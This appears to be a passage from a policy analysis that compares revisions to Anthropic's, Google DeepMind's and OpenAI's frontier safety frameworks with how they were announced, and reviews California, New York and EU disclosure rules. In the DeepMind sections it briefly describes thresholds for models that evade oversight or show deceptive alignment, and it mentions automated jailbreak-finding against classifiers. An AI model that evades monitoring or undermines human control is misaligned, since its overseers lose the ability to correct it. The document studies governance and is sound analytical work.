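GovAI's main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. METR reviewed parts of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it, though Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic could not veto a public review required by the policy, in which reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential.

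Anthropic gave METR much more access for a second review. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models as of July 15 were low, but considers it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". July 15 was a week after version 3.4 took effect and 30 days before Anthropic published the Risk Report, the longest gap the new rule allows.

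The Roadmap is easier to follow than the policy's changelog because Anthropic archives each former goal in its original wording. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one goal on October 6, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find jailbreaks for its biological weapons classifiers, and judged it against the combined findings of participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the October Roadmap also includes a plan for policies on the speed of AI research.

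### A pause after all

Version 3.1 had also added a passage to Appendix A stating that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The company announced the addition on its policy page and said, correctly, that it had always been free to pause. The passage expresses an intention and doesn't bind Anthropic.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay and presented the company's actions as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop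 if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The policy may have played some part. Earlier that month, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, stated that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. But version 3.4 doesn't specify how long such a pause should last or what Anthropic must do before ending it, unless one of the scenarios in Appendix A applies.

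## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: comparing revised frameworks with their announcements

Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) three times, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. In the first revision it dropped its target for how often to test its models, and it didn't mention this in any of the announcements. It published no real list of changes until the third revision. Some of what it dropped was only an aim, which makes the omission less serious. But the company also removed, without saying so, a statement about when it would stop developing a model.

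### The test interval

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said only that it was "aiming" for its sixfold and three-month test intervals. It estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. It also planned a safety buffer of the same size, like the one in Anthropic's first policy.

| Version | When Google DeepMind tests |
|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Aims to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
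| 2.0, February 2025 | Intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in ability |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Assesses a new model for its first external deployment, and later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but reassesses a later version only if it also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk |

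Google DeepMind gave no reason in version 2.0 for replacing the numerical testing intervals with "regularly". Its announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), lists three key updates, none about the timing of tests. The "Updates and changes" section at the end of version 2.0 records only a corrected link to Google's AI Principles. The loss of the interval belongs at level 4.

Google DeepMind's removal of its test interval is a smaller loss than OpenAI's removal of its own two months later, because OpenAI had stated its interval as a minimum. Google DeepMind's was only a target, so waiting for a sevenfold increase would not have broken a promise. The company had also aimed to put version 1.0 into practice only by early 2025, so it withdrew the interval at about the time the interval was due to take effect. However, Semafor reported at the launch that the models "will be reevaluated"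 at each sixfold increase, and readers who relied on that report would reasonably think the company had later broken a promise.

The interval also made the safety buffer easier to check. Under version 2.0, the warning tests must still flag a model that may reach a threshold before the next round of testing. But a buffer that is large enough for six weeks may be far too small for six months, and outsiders no longer know how long it has to last. Google DeepMind says only that it may test more often, or adjust the warning level, if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

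Version 3.0 was firmer in one way. Google DeepMind described what it does, instead of what it intended to do, and tied the assessment to an event that outsiders can see. However, that event doesn't set a date for models that the company trains but doesn't release. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind promised "more detail about our risk assessment process" but didn't explain the new trigger, so this change belongs at level 3.

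Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework adds a second condition for reassessing improved models. Version 3.0 explained that the company reassesses them because an improvement may undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 turns that explanation into a condition, which is easy to miss because most of the wording was already there. For example, if an update made a released model materially better at planning laboratory work, version 3.0 required a new risk assessment. Under version 3.1, the company can skip the full assessment if it doesn't believe the improvement could affect its conclusions.

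The company may run lighter versions of its warning tests to check that belief, which could save a lot of pointless work on minor updates. But, as under OpenAI's second version, it has to judge the danger before deciding whether to test thoroughly. The changelog describes all this as "more detail on our risk management process", which puts the second condition at level 3 as well.

### The autonomy threshold

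One of the original thresholds, Autonomy level 1, covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind was mainly worried about misuse, because such a model could adapt to many kinds of harmful activity and a shortage of money or computers would do little to limit it.

Google DeepMind removed the threshold in version 2.0. Its announcement didn't mention this, but a footnote to the table of thresholds stated and explained the removal, so the change belongs at level 2. The company's reasons were that the section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk, and that the remaining risk of misuse would need no special safeguards in deployment and only moderate security, at level 2 on RAND's scale.

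The second reason is incomplete, since version 2.0 also recommended level 2 security for the weapons and cyber thresholds, yet kept them. The difference must be the judgment that people could safely have access to a self-replicating model without special safeguards. The footnote attributes that judgment to the company's threat models but doesn't describe them.

The new section deals with a different ability. Its first threshold, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, concerns a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control. A model could be good at openly renting servers and copying itself for a criminal without being good at hiding anything from its developer.

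Google DeepMind then weakened the replacement in version 3.0 before later strengthening it. Version 3.0 called the misalignment thresholds "illustrative only" and attached no criteria for accepting the risk. It also dropped version 2.0's recommendations that developers make a safety case for each risk of this kind and test whether monitoring would catch a model that was trying to misbehave. The announcement said that the company had "expanded" the framework to address misaligned models, which was true of models that can speed up AI research, but it gave no indication of these losses (level 3).

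Version 3.1 put Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 back into use as the "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, with almost the same wording. Once a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. The changelog describes this in general terms. None of the later versions restored a threshold for self-replication.

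### Safeguards that depend on other developers

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework did not make any safeguard depend on what other companies did. In the overview of version 2.0, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

The marginal-risk argument is strongest for security against theft, but the clause covered all the protocols in the framework, including the tests. A company has good reason to find out what its own model can do whether or not its rivals do the same. The clause also lacked the conditions that OpenAI attached to its competitor clause that April, such as a public acknowledgment.

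In its announcement, Google DeepMind called security a "collective-action problem" in which one developer's efforts are worth much less if others don't match them, and urged all developers to work towards higher standards. It left out the conclusion it had drawn from this in the framework, where it reserved the right not to follow the framework itself. Most readers would take the announcement as encouragement to the rest of the industry, and few would guess that the framework contained such a clause. The clause belongs at level 3.

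Google DeepMind dropped it by version 3.0, though it kept the argument that its measures can protect society only if others take similar ones. On its own, this unannounced change would strengthen the framework. However, the company also added competitors' models to the criteria for accepting a model's risk. When deciding whether safeguards against misuse are good enough for release, it may consider that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, which would make the added risk of its own release "likely low". It may also accept a lower level of security than the framework recommends if that matches the security of comparable models.

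A related exception became broader. Both versions allow the company to adjust its recommended security if its model is no more capable than models already available. Version 2.0 gave the example of available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The example in version 3.0 specifies only that the available models have weaker security. It would therefore cover a poorly protected rival model that criminals had already used in a serious attack, which the old example excluded.

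Google DeepMind replaced a vague reservation about the whole framework with specific rules about when to take rivals into account. This probably made the framework clearer but did not obviously improve safety. The announcement of version 3.0 mentioned only "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (level 3).

### Putting development on hold

Google DeepMind wrote in version 1.0 of its framework that if a model set off the warning tests before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". This was meant to ensure that no model reached a threshold without appropriate security, or was used at that level without appropriate safeguards.

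In version 2.0, the company's response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention one. Neither step appears in the announcements, so the change belongs at level 4.

Unlike Anthropic's commitment, this was never a promise to pause, because the "additional protocols" could be as modest as a more precise test. Version 3.0 also keeps the rule on release, under which a model that has reached a threshold can go to outside users only after a governance body accepts the safety case for it. But the company no longer says what it would do if a model still in training needed stronger security than it had in place. The criteria for accepting risk do apply to "further development", which implies that development should stop if security is inadequate. The company doesn't state this, however, and it can avoid stopping by judging its existing security adequate.

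Of the changes that Google DeepMind left out of its announcements, this one most deserved a mention because, unlike the test interval, the statement in version 1.0 was not worded as an aim.

### What the 2025 announcements did say

The February 2025 post was accurate about its three main subjects. In it, Google DeepMind introduced an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and admitted that automated monitoring would probably not be enough in the long run. The company also described a new procedure under which a governance body must approve a safety case before general release. The procedure extended one of the stricter levels in version 1.0 to every misuse threshold, and the company explained why. The post left out nothing consequential on either of these two subjects.

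The post's claim of "stronger security protocols" describes the thresholds for AI research much better than those for weapons and cyber capabilities. Version 1.0 had listed several levels of security without assigning them to particular dangers, and the lowest level above ordinary industry practice corresponded to roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind recommended levels 3 and 4 for models that can speed up or automate AI research, but only level 2 for those that cross the weapons or cyber thresholds. The old framework cited an earlier RAND working paper, so the numbers may not be exactly comparable. Google DeepMind also didn't withdraw a promise, since it had never committed to level 3 for a model that could help with weapons.

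*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, leading with a new threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. The new threshold covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The post quoted most of the definition but did not mention that the policy labels the threshold "exploratory". It also announced that the company would review safety cases before using its most advanced research models internally on a large scale, which closed a gap.

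They were less informative about the older thresholds, which they said the company had "sharpened" to identify the most critical threats.

| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on poorly defended organizations | A model drastically reduces the cost, for example by automating the attack | None |
| High-impact cyberattacks | A model reduces the cost at least tenfold, compared with the AI tools of 2024 | A model helps enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI |
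| Faster AI research | A model "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | A model "has been used" to speed up progress substantially from historical rates |
| Automated AI research | A model automates the whole research process at a competitive cost | A model automates the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost |

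The revision removed both the tenfold and the twofold figures, although one would expect sharper definitions to contain more numbers. It also made some thresholds easier to reach. Comparing a model with a world without generative AI makes its contribution to a cyberattack look larger, and automating the work of "any team", if that means a single team, is easier than automating all of AI research.

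Deleting "can" in the third row has the opposite effect, because a model that could greatly accelerate research no longer crosses the threshold until somebody has used it that way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which directly addresses the threshold in version 3.0. Under version 2.0, the company would also have had to consider what the model could do if people used it differently. Taken together, the threshold changes belong at level 3.

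### Version 3.1 and its changelog

Google DeepMind published its first substantive changelog, a list of six items, with version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the changelog refers to more than one new tracked level for weapons, although the policy defines only one.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, notes that v3.1 was the only version of the framework without a press release. Google DeepMind did announce it, in a short note added to Flynn and colleagues' September 2025 post. The note says the company is adding Tracked Capability Levels to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". These are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, one for weapons and one for the stealth abilities described above. The change is at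 level 1 and makes the framework stricter, though the GovAI team member complains that the policy doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

The note leaves out the other main improvement. Version 3.1 raises the recommended security for the weapons, cyber and manipulation thresholds from level 2 to a new "Security Level 2+", meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The added measures include background checks for staff with sensitive access, dedicated teams for insider risk and round-the-clock incident response. The changelog discloses this change but the announcement does not, so the omission belongs at level 2. A year earlier, by contrast, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand.

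The GovAI team member describes Google DeepMind as committing to the higher standard, which slightly overstates the company's position. Google DeepMind still calls the standard a recommendation, and version 3.1 adds that the company may find its security adequate "based on mitigations already in place".

The changelog also says that version 3.1 includes a description of internal governance. The new section is a single paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities, and the GovAI team member objects that it doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when staff disagree. Version 2.0 had named three internal councils that might approve the response to a warning, and had assigned one of them, the AGI Safety Council, to review how the company applied the framework. Version 3.0 dropped those names and its announcement didn't mention the change (level 4), so someone who read only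 the changelog for version 3.1 would think that the description of governance had grown.

Several smaller changes also went without a plain statement in the summaries:

| Version | Change | Effect on Google DeepMind's duties | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | No separate threshold for helping experts develop novel biological threats | Probably weaker | 4 |
| 2.0 | Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats added to biological ones | Stronger | 4 |
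| 3.0 | Yearly update of the framework, with a check on whether the company has followed it | Stronger | 4 |
| 3.1 | Yearly "update" becomes a yearly "review" | Slightly weaker | 4 |
| 3.1 | The company may skip the capability assessment for some low-risk deployments, such as to a few trusted testers | Slightly weaker | 3 |
| 3.1 | The company may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold | Weaker | 3 |
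| 3.1 | The conditions for accepting a risk are now requirements, where version 3.0 had offered them as examples | Stronger | 3 |
| 3.1 | No threshold for models that can undermine control even while monitored | Weaker, though the old threshold was only illustrative | 3 |

The GovAI team member judged version 3.1 a meaningful improvement overall, and comparing the texts supports that view. The exemption for trusted testers is a limited loophole, because a governance body must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

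Version 3.1 was still the latest in late September 2026, according to Rijo. The October report on Gemini 4 Argon includes assessments against the tracked levels that version 3.1 introduced. It also covers independent external testing for all three kinds of misuse, which the framework permits but doesn't require.

### Meta and xAI

Meta published its first framework in the same week as Google DeepMind's version 2.0. METR's December 2025 comparison covers Meta and xAI and accounts for some developers' updated policies. But because it focuses on what the companies' frameworks have in common, it doesn't establish which duties Meta or xAI changed between versions, or whether either company listed its changes for readers.

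## What the law requires developers to say when they change a framework

Since January 1, 2026, California has required large AI developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice, a developer must record how and why it made any update, but it gives that record to a regulator and may not have to publish it. None of these rules requires a complete public list of changes. OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to comply with these rules, so both companies can probably revise their better-known frameworks without having to justify the changes under California law.

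### California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and revisions to the framework itself.

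The law requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The 30 days seem to run from the change, so a company could work under new rules for about four weeks before anyone outside saw them. Anthropic's promise to publish changes to its RSP before they take effect is stricter.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage that risk, or whether they comply with their frameworks. Announcements and changelogs could easily fall under the ban, since they describe how a company manages risk. If a developer claimed stronger testing in a post about a revision that mostly removed tests, the Attorney General would have some basis for an enforcement action.

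A developer that never mentions a change has made no statement about it. An incomplete summary can still mislead, particularly if the developer presents it as complete, but a case over an omission would be harder to win than one over a misleading phrase. A developer may therefore face less legal risk by omitting a change (level 4) than by describing it in wording that hides its effect (level 3), even though readers learn less from the omission.

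The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An employee who writes "more flexible testing" without noticing that a deadline was removed is acting in good faith. But a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to describe a revision without first comparing the old and new texts.

Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Breaking one's own framework counts as a violation, and publishing a modified framework without a justification presumably would too. The Midas Project tracks changes to these policies. In its 2026 critique, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher thinks the penalty does little to deter companies as large as Anthropic, whose revenue Gallagher puts at nearly $20 billion a year at the time. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every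 26 minutes.

Whistleblower protection may matter more than the fines. Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and the law bars their employer from retaliating. Those employees may have seen drafts and internal messages that show whether the company knew its summary was misleading.

### New York's RAISE Act

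New York substantially amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it was due to take effect. The governor signed the original on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats California's rule on material modifications almost word for word, along with its ban on misleading statements. As of November 10, 2026, Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* still listed January 1, 2027, as the law's effective date.

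New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, as California can, but up to $3 million for each later one. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the ten subjects, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. This small difference could affect revisions, because a company that has described its tests in detail has more text to change when it weakens them.

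Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, explains that the original act required a yearly compliance audit by an outside party and publication of a redacted report. The amendment removed that requirement and the act's protections for employees who report safety concerns.

New York's act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. The office could perhaps use this power to require a redline, or a list of every change, without new legislation. Cooley points out that SB 53 gives no comparable power to the California agency that administers it.

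Congress could still override both state laws, as the White House urged it to do in March 2026. The law firm Cooley advised that month that both laws will remain in effect until Congress or the courts act.

### The EU Code of Practice

Of the three texts, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring a full account. Its signatories promise to include a changelog "for any update" of their framework, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. This promise isn't limited to "material" changes, so a signatory can't skip the changelog because it considers a change minor. The Code doesn't specify how detailed the changelog must be, so a company might argue that describing the main changes is enough.

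Signing the Code is optional. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show this another way. The act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027 as the start of enforcement.

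The changelog goes first to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory must give the office unredacted access to an updated framework within five business days of "confirming" the update, meaning that the update has received the approvals required by the signatory's own procedures. Signatories have to publish a summarized version of the framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material. The measure on publication doesn't mention the changelog, so a company could probably publish a revised summary without one.

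The Code also limits what a signatory can delete. A signatory's framework must describe and justify the points at which it will run lighter tests, defined by something like time, training compute or stage of development. A signatory that dropped a fixed testing interval, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025, would need to replace it with another trigger and justify that trigger, though it could be quite loose.

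| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement due from August 2, 2026 |
| Changes covered | Material modifications | Material modifications | Any update |
| What the developer must provide | New text and a justification | New text and a justification | Updated framework with a changelog of how and why, version number and date |
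| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after approval |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |

### How a justification can leave changes out

A developer can give good reasons for a revision without making clear what changed. Anthropic did roughly this when it announced version 3.0 of the RSP, and a court might well accept a post like that as a "justification".

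How much a developer must explain depends on what counts as one modification. Suppose a developer makes ten material changes in a single rewrite, each weakening a duty, and publishes a general essay about the need for flexibility. If the rewrite is one modification, the essay may be enough. If each change is a separate modification, the developer must publish ten justifications, and it would struggle to justify weakening a duty without mentioning that duty. Leaving out all ten could then cost up to $10 million in California, and up to $28 million in New York if the first counted as a first violation and the other nine as subsequent ones.

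The second reading seems better because SB 53 refers to "a material modification" and a justification for "that modification", and the legislature's stated aim was to give the public timely and accurate information. But an analysis for the California Legislature described the disclosure rules as light, noting that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them, and a company would cite that in its defence.

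Neither state requires a developer to show the old wording next to the new, or even to keep the old version online. A reader who wants to check the justification against the changes therefore needs the company's archive or a copy that someone else saved.

### Who decides what is material

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". The statute uses nearly the same phrase in one other place, but there it refers to changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, which doesn't clarify when a change to a document is material. The developer therefore makes the first decision about whether a change is material. It can do this privately, and if it decides the change isn't material, it doesn't have to explain why to the public. The Attorney General can challenge the decision, but only after noticing the change.

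A court might borrow a test from securities law, where a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For a safety framework, the court might ask whether a reasonable reader would want to know of the change before relying on the developer's promises. Most of the weakened duties in OpenAI's version 2 would probably be material under that test. But a developer's lawyers could propose a narrower test that hardly any single edit would meet, such as whether the change makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely.

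In the spring of 2025, Anthropic twice weakened its security rules for the same kind of model, in updates that it called minor. If a company is allowed to judge each update separately, it could find both immaterial and justify neither, although together they would clearly have needed a justification. The EU Code avoids this problem because it covers any update.

### The separate compliance documents

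All these duties apply to a particular document, and at OpenAI and Anthropic it isn't the one that outside critics usually read.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as both its framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. The full European version is a separate document. OpenAI will continue to use the Preparedness Framework for "OpenAI's own approach" to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

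OpenAI promises to document changes and justifications for material updates to the FGF in a changelog and publish it within 30 days, which goes slightly further than SB 53 requires. Since SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, California could enforce this promise. OpenAI's legal function oversees the updates. The FGF doesn't specify who decides whether an update is material, but presumably the lawyers have a large say. Two boards or their committees receive material updates "for oversight", which isn't the same as approving them.

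Anthropic had divided its documents in the same way five months earlier. In a post on December 19, 2025, it presented a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and wrote that the RSP "will remain our voluntary safety policy". It repeated the distinction on its transparency page in July 2026. All RSP revisions from version 3.0 onwards came after SB 53 took effect, but the duty to justify them probably didn't apply because the RSP is voluntary.

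In the December post, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment two months later. Whether or not it did so quietly, SB 53 seems to have had little effect on how it explained the withdrawal. The company's promise to log every change to the RSP is also voluntary, so California probably can't penalize a poor changelog entry as a breach of Anthropic's legal framework.

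It is less clear which document Google relies on in California. If it is the Frontier Safety Framework, SB 53 already applied to version 3.1, which Google DeepMind published in April 2026. Google would then have had to justify loosening its rule on reassessing models, if that change was material. If Google keeps a separate compliance document, it probably did not have to justify the change.

### Whether edits to the voluntary framework escape the duty

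The Attorney General could argue that SB 53 also covers changes to the Preparedness Framework and the RSP. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both documents fit that description. OpenAI has also written that the Preparedness Framework and the FGF "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the FGF refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. If OpenAI rewrote that appendix, it would change the procedure described in its legal framework without editing the FGF.

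The companies probably have the better argument in general, because the statute requires "a" framework on ten listed subjects and each company has clearly identified one. The appendix is a harder case. OpenAI has also committed to keeping the FGF up to date with its policies under these laws, and several of the FGF's risk tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's thresholds nearly verbatim. If OpenAI changed one of those thresholds, it would probably have to amend the FGF too, and the California duty would then apply.

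The ban on misleading statements is broader. It covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, as well as statements about compliance with the legal framework. A misleading announcement of a new RSP or Preparedness Framework could therefore violate it, even if the company did not have to justify the revision.

Gallagher calls Anthropic's arrangement a "dual-track system", in which the detailed commitments aren't legally binding and the binding document is vague. On Gallagher's account, the FCF defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed it would learn little. Gallagher also objects that nothing in the law stops a company from weakening its commitments when they become inconvenient, which is true of all three texts. They regulate how a developer explains a change, and SB 53 would permit a drastic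 change if the developer justified it frankly.

There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. If every sentence of the RSP could lead to a $1 million penalty, Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to remove the ambitious ones, and the public might get only a cautious document. Gallagher also reports policy analyst Dean Ball's view that SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best ones.

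The compliance documents are narrower than the voluntary frameworks in some respects, but they also cover risks that the voluntary frameworks have dropped. Anthropic removed cyber operations and nuclear and radiological weapons from the RSP in February 2026, but the FCF covers all of them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the FGF lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, among its systemic risks. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and sets no tiers for it. A reader who follows only the voluntary frameworks would wrongly think that the companies had stopped covering these dangers in any framework.

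### A hypothetical case: OpenAI's fine-tuning promise under these rules

Suppose all these rules had been in force and had applied to the Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, when OpenAI narrowed its promise to test models fine-tuned for misuse.

Under SB 53, version 2 as a whole would clearly have been a material modification. OpenAI would have had until May 15 to publish the text and a justification. It published the text on the first day, along with an announcement that gave some reasons. If the whole revision counted as one modification, OpenAI could have complied without mentioning fine-tuning.

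If each change counted separately, this one would probably have been material. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and fine-tuning can change the result of that assessment. OpenAI could reply that it still used strong methods to bring out a model's abilities and still planned to fine-tune models whose weights it would release. That reply has some merit, but it would have been a justification for the change, and OpenAI would have had to publish it.

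The ban on misleading statements would have added little. OpenAI's statements about its testing methods in the changelog were true. The Attorney General would have had to show that they were still materially misleading, and OpenAI could have claimed good faith. New York's rules would have led to the same result as California's, unless the new office had already required a list of changes.

The EU Code would have made the omission hardest to defend. It requires a changelog that describes "how and why" a framework has changed, so OpenAI should have stated that its general promise to test fine-tuned models had become conditional, and explained why. The Code also requires an assessment at least once a year that records any failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it. If OpenAI stopped running these tests before it withdrew the general promise, as the published evidence suggests, the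 assessment should have recorded that. But OpenAI would have had to send the changelog to the AI Office, and people outside the Commission might have seen only a summary of the new framework.

The result would have been different if OpenAI had already kept two documents in April 2025, as it does now. The FGF promises "state-of-the-art evaluations" and doesn't mention tests on models fine-tuned for misuse. If its legal framework had been a document like that, OpenAI could have withdrawn the promise to run those tests from the Preparedness Framework without changing the text that SB 53 covers, and it probably would not have had to give the public a justification.
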